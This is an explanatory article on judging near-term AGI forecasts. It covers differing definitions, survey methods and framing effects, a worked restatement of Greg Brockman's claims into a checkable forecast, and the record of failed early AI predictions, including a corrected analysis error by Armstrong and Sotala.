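# How to assess forecasts of near-term artificial general intelligence against the record of deployed narrow AI

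## What near-term AGI forecasts claim, and how to state one so that it can be checked

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. Several leaders of the largest AI companies expect it soon. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues noted in *AI 2027* (April 2025) that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. By September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was telling reporters that he personally believed his company had achieved it (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Many researchers expect it to take much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), a report on a standing panel of forecasters, gives 2050 as the experts' median date. The cognitive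 scientist Gary Marcus thinks that large language models, the text-predicting programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are entirely the wrong approach to AGI.

Sceptics and people who expect AGI soon both argue from the record of earlier AI. Marcus told an audience at the Royal Society in October 2025 that he had spent 25 years hearing researchers promise a fix next year with a little more data (reported in R&D World). Other sceptics point to seventy years of missed predictions, and to self-driving cars and medical AI that reached the market late and did less than their makers had promised. People who expect AGI soon cite more recent evidence. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most had underestimated the pace of progress. They also argue that a program which only drives cars is a poor guide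 to a model that drafts contracts and writes software. Applying either argument requires a definite forecast, and "AGI by 2030" is much less definite than it looks.

### Terms and stages

A narrow AI system is built for one kind of task, such as driving, chess or reading medical scans. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, is an example. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, is a single trained model that people use for many kinds of task. It is not necessarily AGI, because it can attempt nearly every task and still do many of them badly.

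The definition of AGI above is close to the one that Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) adopt in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, their review for RAND, an American policy research organisation. It is also close to the definition in OpenAI's founding charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "cognitive" matters because, without it, "most economically valuable work" includes plumbing, nursing and bricklaying, and the forecast becomes partly a forecast about robots.

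Sarma and colleagues list seven other definitions in use, some very different from this one. One requires a system to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, including learning new skills, which is a much higher standard than matching an ordinary worker. Another, from Hendrycks and colleagues, scores a model as a percentage by comparing it with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory a particular weakness. Some influential forecasting models use the term "transformative AI", which means AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. No laboratory test could establish that a system meets that definition, because it refers only to consequences.

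Much confusion comes from running together three stages:

- capability, which is what a system can do under test, perhaps only inside the company that made it;
- deployment, which is its regular use in real work;
- societal effect, which is the change in output, jobs or institutions that follows.

Computer scientists mostly forecast capability, and economists mostly forecast societal effect. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The delay between a new capability and its adoption or effect has varied widely. Factories took two to four decades to get the full productivity gain from electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

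Forecasts about deployment are often the easiest to check, because someone is already collecting the data. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) prefers specific questions to vague ones about AGI. His example is the question of when self-driving cars will account for 20% of American ride-hailing trips, which people can answer without agreeing on what intelligence is.

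### How far the definition moves the date

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asking about human-level AI in two ways. It asks some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which it defines as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about full automation of labour, the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than humans.

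The combined answers of the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, a gap of 69 years between two descriptions that sound much the same.

Logically the gap should not be there. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task would also beat them at every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's wording does not bear this out: it asks when people could build such machines, and leaves aside whether anyone has bought them. (By its own account, language models did the primary drafting of the RAND review and researchers then checked and revised it. On this point it needs some care, since it also attaches to the 2023 result an older and easier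 definition of HLMI, under which machines need only do most professions as well as a typical person.)

The next round of the survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, also found a large gap between the two dates. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business press, both dates had moved earlier, to 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation, which narrowed the gap to 56 years. AI Impacts says it is unclear why the gap is so large, though it thinks differences in definition and phrasing explain part of it. Someone quoting "what AI researchers think" could therefore cite either date from the same survey.

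The wording of a question affects forecasts even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which a milestone has a given probability of happening, such as 50%, and asks others for the probability that it will happen by a given year. Someone with a settled view would give matching answers to both questions, but respondents' answers don't match. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts forecasts for a single definition by ten to fifteen years.

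The analyst then has to turn thousands of answers into one date. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes two steps, both of which require judgement. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst fits a smooth curve through each person's three points, then combines all the curves into one. The method of combining can matter a lot. If three imaginary researchers give 50% dates of 2030, 2045 and 2150, the median is 2045 but the average is 2075, because the one very late answer raises the average. A survey's headline year depends on choices like this, and few people who quote it know which ones were made.

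AI researchers disagree about when AGI will arrive even when they are given the same definition, so the dispute is not only about words. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers using one definition: a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it had no training for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it within three to five, and 3.9% thought it could not be done at all. The sample is small, so the percentages should not be given much weight, but the spread is wide. Sarma and colleagues report similar disagreement among people who work in one organisation and look at the same data.

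### The forecasts in circulation

Company leaders usually predict AGI without defining it. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at Davos in early 2026 that AGI would likely come within a few years and possibly by 2027, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave it about a 50% chance by 2030. The article is imprecise, and wrongly gives the 2023 survey's HLMI median as 2040. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that Amodei made a narrower claim at the same meeting, which at least specifies a kind of work. He said the industry was six to twelve months from AI handling most software engineering from start to finish.

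The last prediction in the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, reads only "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), observes that the report includes grades for its own predictions each year but no definition by which to grade this one.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is more careful. It forecasts an "Automated Coder", which is a milestone on the way to AGI and covers one occupation. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. No company is likely to face that choice, so an outsider would have to infer what the company would do. The update gives each forecaster's range as well as a median. Lifland's median is January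 2030, but he puts the 10% point at June 2027 and leaves a 10% chance that the Automated Coder arrives after October 2070. Kokotajlo's range is much narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030.

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, runs two AGI questions. In its July 2026 list of AGI questions, the community forecast "weakly general AI" for August 2028 and the "first general AI system" for October 2032. Sarma and colleagues warn that Metaculus sets a lower bar than many definitions of AGI do. Its criteria have to be verifiable, which narrows what a system must do and makes the criteria easier to meet. The researchers suspect that this makes such dates systematically early.

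| Forecaster | Event | Date | Conditions and gaps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, early 2026 | AGI, undefined | Within a few years, possibly by 2027 | No probability | TechBullion |
| Demis Hassabis, early 2026 | AGI, undefined | About 50% by 2030 | None stated | TechBullion |
| Greg Brockman, September 2026 | AGI, by his own judgement | Already here | Leaves the verdict to users | Fried |
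| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 | No probability | Lee |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) | If development goes as fast as is technically feasible | Lifland and colleagues |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | Passing the site's listed criteria | Metaculus question list |
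| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | Passing the site's listed criteria | Metaculus question list |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 | About 10% of those invited replied | Portfolio |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Full automation of labour | 2098 | As above | Portfolio |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050 | Only if it happens before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |

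The conditions in the fourth column change the meaning of the dates. For the LEAP figure, the institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then asked for the year if so. The experts' median answer to the first part was 80%. If we treat the panel as a single person, the chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the chance reaches 50% some way after 2050. A headline saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 drops the condition and overstates the panel's confidence.

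The panel's definition is also strict. According to Lee, it requires AGI to outperform a top-10% professional on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. This may explain much of the gap between LEAP's date of 2050 and Metaculus's 2032, though it is unclear how much.

The AI Futures dates do not account for any decision to slow down. Fried reports that OpenAI made such a decision in 2026, when it held back the release of its GPT-6 Astra model to add safety tests. A reader who thinks companies or governments will do more of this should expect later dates than the table shows, even if the technical forecast is right.

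The survey in the table has its own weaknesses. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. Staff at the leading AI companies now publish less in those venues, so the authors think the survey under-represents them. The answers were also over 18 months old when they were published.

### Restating a forecast

A forecast is checkable if two people who disagree about it today would agree, when it falls due, on whether it came true. Specifying eight details is usually enough to make a forecast checkable.

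1. The system. Is it a model by itself, or a model together with software that manages its memory and tools? On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reported two scores for it on one set of puzzle environments. It got 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around it and 99.9% with software that used features OpenAI had designed.
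2. The task set, meaning a list from which a stranger could draw examples. "Cognitive work" is not a list.
3. The success rate, along with the quality and cost that count as success. HLMI has to be cheaper than a human worker, while LEAP's AGI may cost five times as much.
4. The stage: capability, deployment or societal effect.
5. The date, as a day on the calendar. "Soon" and "this decade" invite argument later.
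6. The probability that the event happens by that date.
7. The conditions under which the forecast lapses, such as a war or a legal halt to training.
8. The judge, who should have no stake in the answer.

A forecast needs a probability as well as a date, because a year alone can mean different things. Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* to mean that its authors expected AGI in that year, and a year later Observer was still writing of a "prophesied AGI moment" in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 to say that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode and median can easily differ. Suppose a forecaster gives 15% to 2027, 12% to 2028, 8% to 2029, 6% to 2030 and the remaining 59% to everything after. The most likely year is 2027, but the forecaster thinks AGI will more likely than not arrive after 2030.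 If 2027 passes without AGI, that would count only slightly against this forecast, but heavily against one that gave 2027 a 90% chance.

Using a panel as the judge can cause subtler problems. An earlier LEAP question described three scenarios for progress by the end of 2030 and asked what share of the panel would pick each as the best match, so the answers are forecasts of the panel's opinions. Someone who is sure that the rapid scenario will happen, but also sure that only a third of the panel will pick it, should answer "a third". It would be wrong to report that answer as a one-third probability of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after a reader pointed out an error of this kind, according to the discussion beneath its *Introducing LEAP*.

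*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from MIT, gives a nearly complete forecast. It projects that, if recent trends persist, the leading language models will by 2030 complete most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success, at minimally sufficient quality. The study collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of AI performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, derived from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

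That covers the system, the tasks, the standard, the date and the judges, and the stage is plainly capability. The problem is the condition that the trend persists, because it could excuse any miss. If the success rate in 2030 turned out to be 75%, a defender could say that the trend did not persist, so the forecast never applied. A condition should be checkable separately from the outcome, like the amount of computing power that companies buy. Otherwise the forecaster should drop it and state a probability that the trend will hold.

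### Greg Brockman's forecast

In a spring 2026 interview with the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz, Brockman said that OpenAI had settled the question of how far text models can go, and that "it is going to go to AGI" (Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). In the more specific part of the interview, quoted by R&D World, he put himself at "70 to 80% there" and thought it "extremely clear" that AGI would come "within the next couple years". He said it would still be "jagged", very strong at some things and weak at others, but at a minimum able to do almost "any intellectual task of how you use your computer".

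This is quite a good forecast for a public statement by a company leader, because it gives a kind of task and a rough date. It still needs work before it can be checked, and the right-hand column below shows one way to do that.

| Particular | What Brockman said | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| System | "The AI" | One general-purpose model with its ordinary tools and no human help during the task |
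| Task set | Almost any intellectual task done on a computer | 1,000 tasks drawn at random from a public catalogue of computer-based work; "almost any" means 950 of them |
| Success rate | A "floor" | At least 16 successes in 20 attempts at each of the 950, at a quality an employer would accept |
| Stage | "Have AGI" | Capability |
| Date | "Within the next couple years" | By the end of April 2028 |
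| Probability | "Extremely clear" | 90% |
| Conditions | None | None, so a pause or a new law counts as a miss |
| Judge | None | Experienced workers in each occupation, who do not know whether a person or a machine did the work |

Every figure in that column is a judgment call, and Brockman might well reject some of them. The 90% especially is a guess at the probability meant by "extremely clear".

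The floor, meaning the minimum performance on any task, is the most demanding part of Brockman's claim, and an average can hide it. Suppose a model succeeds 95% of the time at 90 tasks out of 100, and 10% of the time at the other ten. Its average success rate is 86.5%, which seems close to the MIT projection for 2030. But it fails nine times in ten on a tenth of the tasks, which is exactly the unevenness that Brockman says will no longer matter. Only a task-by-task minimum can test his claim. Such a test is feasible, since 1,000 tasks with 20 attempts each would require 20,000 evaluations, about a third of the number Mertens and colleagues collected.

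A model whose true success rate is 80% on every task will, because of chance, score 16 or more out of 20 on only about 63% of tasks, and so would fail the test badly. A model with a true rate of 90% would pass on about 96% of them. The rule as written therefore requires roughly 90% reliability on nearly every task. Someone who means 80% should allow for chance or run more attempts.

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman told reporters that he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra qualified and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to a report in The New Stack, which Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" at the same briefing. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called it "a very poorly defined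 term" (Hindustan Times, in *GPT-6 Astra*).

In about five months, Brockman's estimate of progress toward AGI went from 70 or 80% to 100%. The models had certainly improved in that time, but we can't tell from his words whether they improved by that much or he lowered his standard for AGI, because he never said what that standard was.

Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* lists three separate tests that OpenAI has attached to the term AGI. The first, in its charter, is based on economically valuable work. The second is financial: a 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. In April 2026 the two companies rewrote their deal so that payments no longer depended on technical progress. The third test is Brockman's personal judgement.

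The evidence at the launch consisted largely of scores on hard mathematics, puzzles and computer security, where problems have definite answers. OpenAI's benchmark for economic work, GDPval, covers tasks from 44 occupations and comes much closer to the charter's definition. Tech Trenches found no GDPval result for Astra in the launch announcement or the safety documentation. The omission proves nothing either way, and GDPval scores single tasks, which fall well short of a job held for months. But the launch figures neither confirm nor refute the restated forecast, which runs until April 2028.

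Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already arrived, a stronger claim than Brockman made in the spring, with much less to support it. His working definition, as R&D World describes it, was an AI agent that creates an app which goes viral and is briefly worth a billion dollars before it "kind of dies away". Judged by the same eight particulars, this is a different kind of claim. The task set has only one item, and there is no required success rate because a single success is enough. If 100,000 agents tried and one got lucky, the definition would be met at a success rate of 0.001%. A system that unreliable would fall below Brockman's floor. Huang himself put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero, and building and running companies is a fair part of what most people mean by economically valuable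 work.

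## What the failed predictions of general AI show

People have been making forecasts like Brockman's since the 1950s, and the dates they predicted have passed without AGI. How much this should count against today's forecasts depends partly on what the early researchers predicted, which is often not what people quote.

### The early predictions

Luke Muehlhauser, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tracked down the original texts of many early predictions to read them in context. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973.

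Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, said in a 1957 talk that the world already had machines "that think, that learn, and that create". He said they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". He gave no date for that, but he predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion (it took forty) and write music that critics would value. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do".

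Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. By 1967 he had become "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm".

I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, was more precise than either of them, and he revised his dates in public.

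| Year | What Good predicted | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | 1979, with a range of 1972 to 1989 | 20 |
| 1962 | A machine that designs better machines, leading to an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", better than any person at every intellectual activity | More probable than not by the end of the century | Up to 35 |
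| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994, give or take ten years | 24 |

Good's 1959 forecast has the same two-part form as the LEAP figure of 2050. His estimate of twenty years applied only if someone built the machine within a century, which he thought "odds on". The century ends in 2059, so that part of the forecast has not failed.

People often quote Simon's line about "any work that a man can do" without its context. Simon was using comparative advantage to predict how people and machines would divide work. Under that principle, people do the jobs where the machines' lead is smallest, even if machines can do everything. He expected people in 1980 to keep some jobs in rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some unstructured problem-solving and some face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like high-level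 machine intelligence (HLMI), under which machines would be cheaper than people at every task.

Simon distinguished what machines could do "technologically" from what would happen "economically". His claim about the technology was as sweeping as it sounds, and it was wrong, but he didn't predict that people would have no work by 1980.

Another famous quotation is probably not genuine. In November 1970, *Life* magazine ran an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person. Minsky denied the quotation when he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he said it was "made up". The first denial matters because it came before anyone could know that the prediction would fail.

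The rest of the article is also unreliable. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and thought the robot could explore the moon for months by itself, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said many of the quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Muehlhauser did not have a copy of Minsky's rebuttal and could not be sure what Minsky expected in 1970. But the 1967 passage, which Minsky published himself, can still be used as an example of his overconfidence.

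### Was AGI always twenty years away?

According to a popular saying, AGI is always twenty years away. Good's forecasts fit this well. In 1959, his central date for a useful artificial brain was 1979, twenty years away. By 1970, his central date had moved to 1994, twenty-four years away, although that forecast was for an ultraintelligent machine, which is a higher bar.

A 1972 survey shows that ordinary opinion in the field was much more cautious than Minsky's or Good's while their forecasts were still open. In the survey, which the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence gave their views on when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 (rounded figures). Nearly three-quarters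 therefore thought AGI was more than 20 years away. If the answers in the middle group were evenly spread, the median date was about 2014. The largest group put it after 2022, and few people would say that they were wrong. The survey did not measure how confident the respondents were.

For the next twenty years, experts made very few predictions of this kind. A collection that Muehlhauser examined has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, narrow programs for commercial use. The term "AI winter" dates from a 1984 panel at which senior researchers warned colleagues against overselling.

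The largest test of the saying comes from Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had compiled for the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI. Only 95 of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI, and they gave it in many different forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year:

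- for a range, he took the midpoint;
- for a year with a 50% probability attached, he took that year;
- for a group of experts, he took the median expert's date;
- for a prediction of partial AI or superintelligence with no other estimate, he took the date as it stood.

Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. This is a noticeable cluster, since a ten-year band would hold only 20% of the predictions if they were spread evenly over the following fifty years. But almost two-thirds fell outside that range, and predictions were often fifty years apart.

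Some of the cluster may come from how Armstrong turned words into dates. He had to decide whether a phrase like "within forty years" meant a range starting immediately or a deadline. That prediction would fall in the middle of the cluster if he read it as a range, but well outside it if he read it as a deadline.

Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster weak evidence that experts prefer dates in that range. They also tested and rejected the idea that people predict AI just in time to save themselves from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) also found weak evidence of a habit of predicting AI about twenty years ahead, and little evidence that the habit comes from bias, so the saying exaggerates a mild tendency.

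### The spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala also made the more damaging claim that nobody could tell the experts' predictions from anyone else's. In their data, 21 of 62 experts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-experts (39%) chose a date 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the claim and added that the two groups' predictions were about equally scattered, with standard deviations of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. If this were right, years of working on AI would seem to make no difference to a person's forecast.

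The claim rested on a misread spreadsheet. By June 2015 AI Impacts was warning that the analysis contained errors, and it explained what had gone wrong in a 2016 post. The public version of the data has no column for whether a person is an expert, but it has one for how the person arrived at the prediction, with eight possible entries, such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 of the 95 predictions have the entry "expert authority", which is the number of experts that Armstrong and Sotala reported. Sotala suggested that this entry had been mistaken for a label marking experts, and both he and Armstrong accepted that the finding was based on an error.

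"Expert authority" seems to have meant that a prediction relied on an expert's intuition and gave no further reasons. An AI researcher who supported a date with a model or an argument therefore counted as a non-expert in the analysis. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of general intelligence, was classed as a non-expert, and Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist, as an expert. Five people, including Good, were in both groups because they had given reasons on one occasion and not on another. The study therefore partly compared people with themselves, though these duplicates make up only a little over 10% of the data.

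Armstrong then redid the analysis with people grouped by occupation. "AGI researchers" here are people who work specifically on general intelligence, rather than on AI more broadly.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
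| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups do look different, though Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse. The difference doesn't make any group accurate, because the predictions still disagree by decades and most of them must be wrong by a wide margin.

The similarity between failed predictions and the rest is also weaker evidence than it looks. By 2012, only predictions that AGI would arrive by then could have failed. A 1965 prediction of AGI in sixty years would still have been open, so it couldn't have been among the failures however bad it was.

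Sarma and colleagues cite the 2014 paper in their 2026 review to support the more cautious claim that methods of forecasting AI have limited track records.

### Which predictions get recorded

Armstrong's corrected figures suggest that published forecasts are early partly because people who think AGI is close are more likely to make a career of it, and journalists and researchers then ask them for dates. AI Impacts guessed that drawing predictions from these optimistic groups makes the median about two decades earlier. It guessed that relying on volunteered statements instead of surveys, which also reach people with nothing striking to say, makes the median earlier by less than another decade.

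The same thing happened in the early years of the field. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications don't discuss when human-level AI might arrive, and he suspects that doubters had less motive to write about it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, probably had a stronger reputation than Simon or Minsky at the time. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. When Minsky offered optimistic bets at a 1961 panel discussion on what an IBM computer might one day do, John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs, asked, "Will I live so long?" and said he did not know what was going to happen. Shannon and Pierce gave no dates, so a database of predicted dates can't include these statements.

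Muehlhauser examined a narrow sample of 65 individual forecasts, an edited version of the Singularity Institute's collection. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. One of those futurists had co-founded the Singularity Institute, and most of the interviews appeared on a website the institute created. Researchers with different contacts might have found a fairly different set of forecasts.

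The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online catalogue of 37 forecasts going back to 1958, is a more extreme case. According to its *Methodology & scope* page, it includes only predictions that events have falsified, that their makers have retracted, or that are still open. It therefore excludes any prediction that came true, including correct predictions that AGI would not arrive by some date.

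Nobody can measure accuracy from a list that includes only failed predictions. Suppose two forecasters each make 100 predictions, and the first gets 90 right while the second gets 10 right. The list would show 10 failures for the first and 90 for the second. A reader who didn't know how many predictions each had made might see that the second was wrong more often, but couldn't tell that the first was usually right.

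The archive lists the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecast that by 2019 computers would routinely pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers check predictions from his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and the results were surprisingly good, although his own assessment of the predictions was very inaccurate. The archive leaves out his successes because it collects only failed predictions. By contrast, the State of AI Report logs all its forecasts and gives a hit rate of 53% for the 59 graded since 2018.

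A catalogue of failed dates for AGI also leaves out sceptics who were too pessimistic. Mortimer Taube, a librarian who wrote one of the first books against AI, argued in 1961 that translation requires intuition and that computers can't have it. Computers now translate routinely, but Taube isn't in such a catalogue because he gave no date for AGI.

The archive's stated purpose is ["neither ridicule nor vindication"](The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions), and it can be a useful record of what prominent people said if readers check the entries. It still attributes the *Life* quotation to Minsky. It also omits the passage on comparative advantage from Simon's line and dates the line to 1965, five years after he first wrote it. Its methodology page invites corrections.

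### What a false alarm is evidence of

Suppose that the worst version of the story is true, and experts predict AGI whether or not it is near. To see what follows, take a 10% chance that AGI will arrive within twenty years, and suppose that experts announce it 80% of the time in either case. Now imagine 1,000 such situations:

- AGI is near in 100 of them, and experts announce it in 80 of those;
- AGI is not near in the other 900, and experts announce it in 720 of those.

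That makes 800 announcements, of which 80 are right. The chance of AGI after an announcement is 80 in 800, or 10%, the same as before it. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, is 80% divided by 80%, or 1. The announcement is therefore no reason to raise or lower the 10% estimate.

A prediction that AGI is near would be evidence against it only if experts were less likely to make that prediction when AGI was near than when it was not. Suppose AGI was near in 100 of 1,000 cases, and experts predicted it in 60% of those cases and 90% of the others. Only 60 of their 870 predictions would be right, so a prediction would lower the chance that AGI was near from 10% to about 7%. It's hard to see why experts would behave like this. A record of failed predictions can justify ignoring a new one, but not treating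 it as a sign that AGI isn't near.

Seventy years without AGI would be equally strong evidence if nobody had predicted anything. The failed predictions add a rough estimate of how often experts give false alarms, though it depends heavily on the sample. The rate is close to 100% among the famous names, but we know their predictions because they were so bold. In the 1972 survey of 67 people, it was 27%. If 80% of such a group would say "within twenty years" when AGI really was that close, the likelihood ratio for one randomly chosen member saying so is about 3, which would raise a 10% chance of AGI within twenty years to about 25%. This is only an illustration, because the 80% is a guess and the sample is small. But it shows that the early record as a whole does not make expert opinion worthless.

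A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and still argue that the failures show researchers consistently underestimate how hard general intelligence is. If they still do, their dates will keep coming out too early, and we should move today's dates later. In a 1965 report for RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described a pattern in which AI researchers had some early success, made lofty claims, ran into unexpected difficulty and ended in disappointment. He correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too.

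This reply has considerable merit, because the early optimists had good reasons for their predictions. Armstrong and colleagues examined the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, the summer meeting that gave AI its name. In it, Minsky, Shannon and two others proposed that ten people spend two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts, and they expected significant progress on at least one. They divided the problem into parts, and they knew that computers could already do mathematics that had once required highly skilled people. Nobody had yet discovered that understanding ordinary English would be much harder. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time, yet it was badly wrong, while Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, was largely right.

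But anyone who looked could have found reasons for doubt. Muehlhauser thinks he might well have believed the optimists if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject in those years, mostly talking to them, but that with more than 40 hours he would probably have ended up closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce.

The failed predictions of early AI researchers count most against current forecasts that repeat their reasoning. Many researchers of the 1950s and 60s believed that a machine that mastered chess would have captured the core of human thought. They inferred general ability from success at something that people find difficult. Anyone who now expects AGI mainly because of models' scores in advanced mathematics is making a similar inference, and the early failures are a direct reason to doubt it. They give much less reason to doubt a forecast based on how models perform at a wide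 range of ordinary jobs.

Feedback also matters, since the research on expert judgement that Armstrong and Sotala drew on finds that experts do well when they quickly learn whether they were right, and badly when they don't. Simon and Minsky had no such feedback to learn from, but a forecaster today can predict what models will do next year and then find out. A record of doing this often and well is a reason to listen to a forecaster, which Simon didn't give and which someone who has only ever predicted a date for AGI doesn't give either.

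Some of the early mistakes were about hardware, and forecasters can now avoid them. In 1961 Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. By one comparison that Muehlhauser quotes, a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than the 704. But better estimates of hardware were not enough. The roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power and predicted in 1988 that computers would have humanlike abilities by about 2010. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions notes that the hardware improved as he predicted, but computers did not gain those abilities by then.

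Moravec assumed that enough work and resources would produce AGI, which makes it a matter of what Armstrong and Sotala call grind. People can predict grind fairly well, but they are very bad at predicting insight, which is why mathematicians seldom say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about whether larger versions of current systems will be enough for AGI or whether it needs a fundamental breakthrough. If it does need one, today's forecasters are in much the same position as Simon and Moravec, and the sceptic is right to distrust their dates. Their forecasts would then need a much wider range as well as a later date, since nobody can say whether a missing idea will take one year or forty.

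## Turning seventy years without AGI into a starting probability

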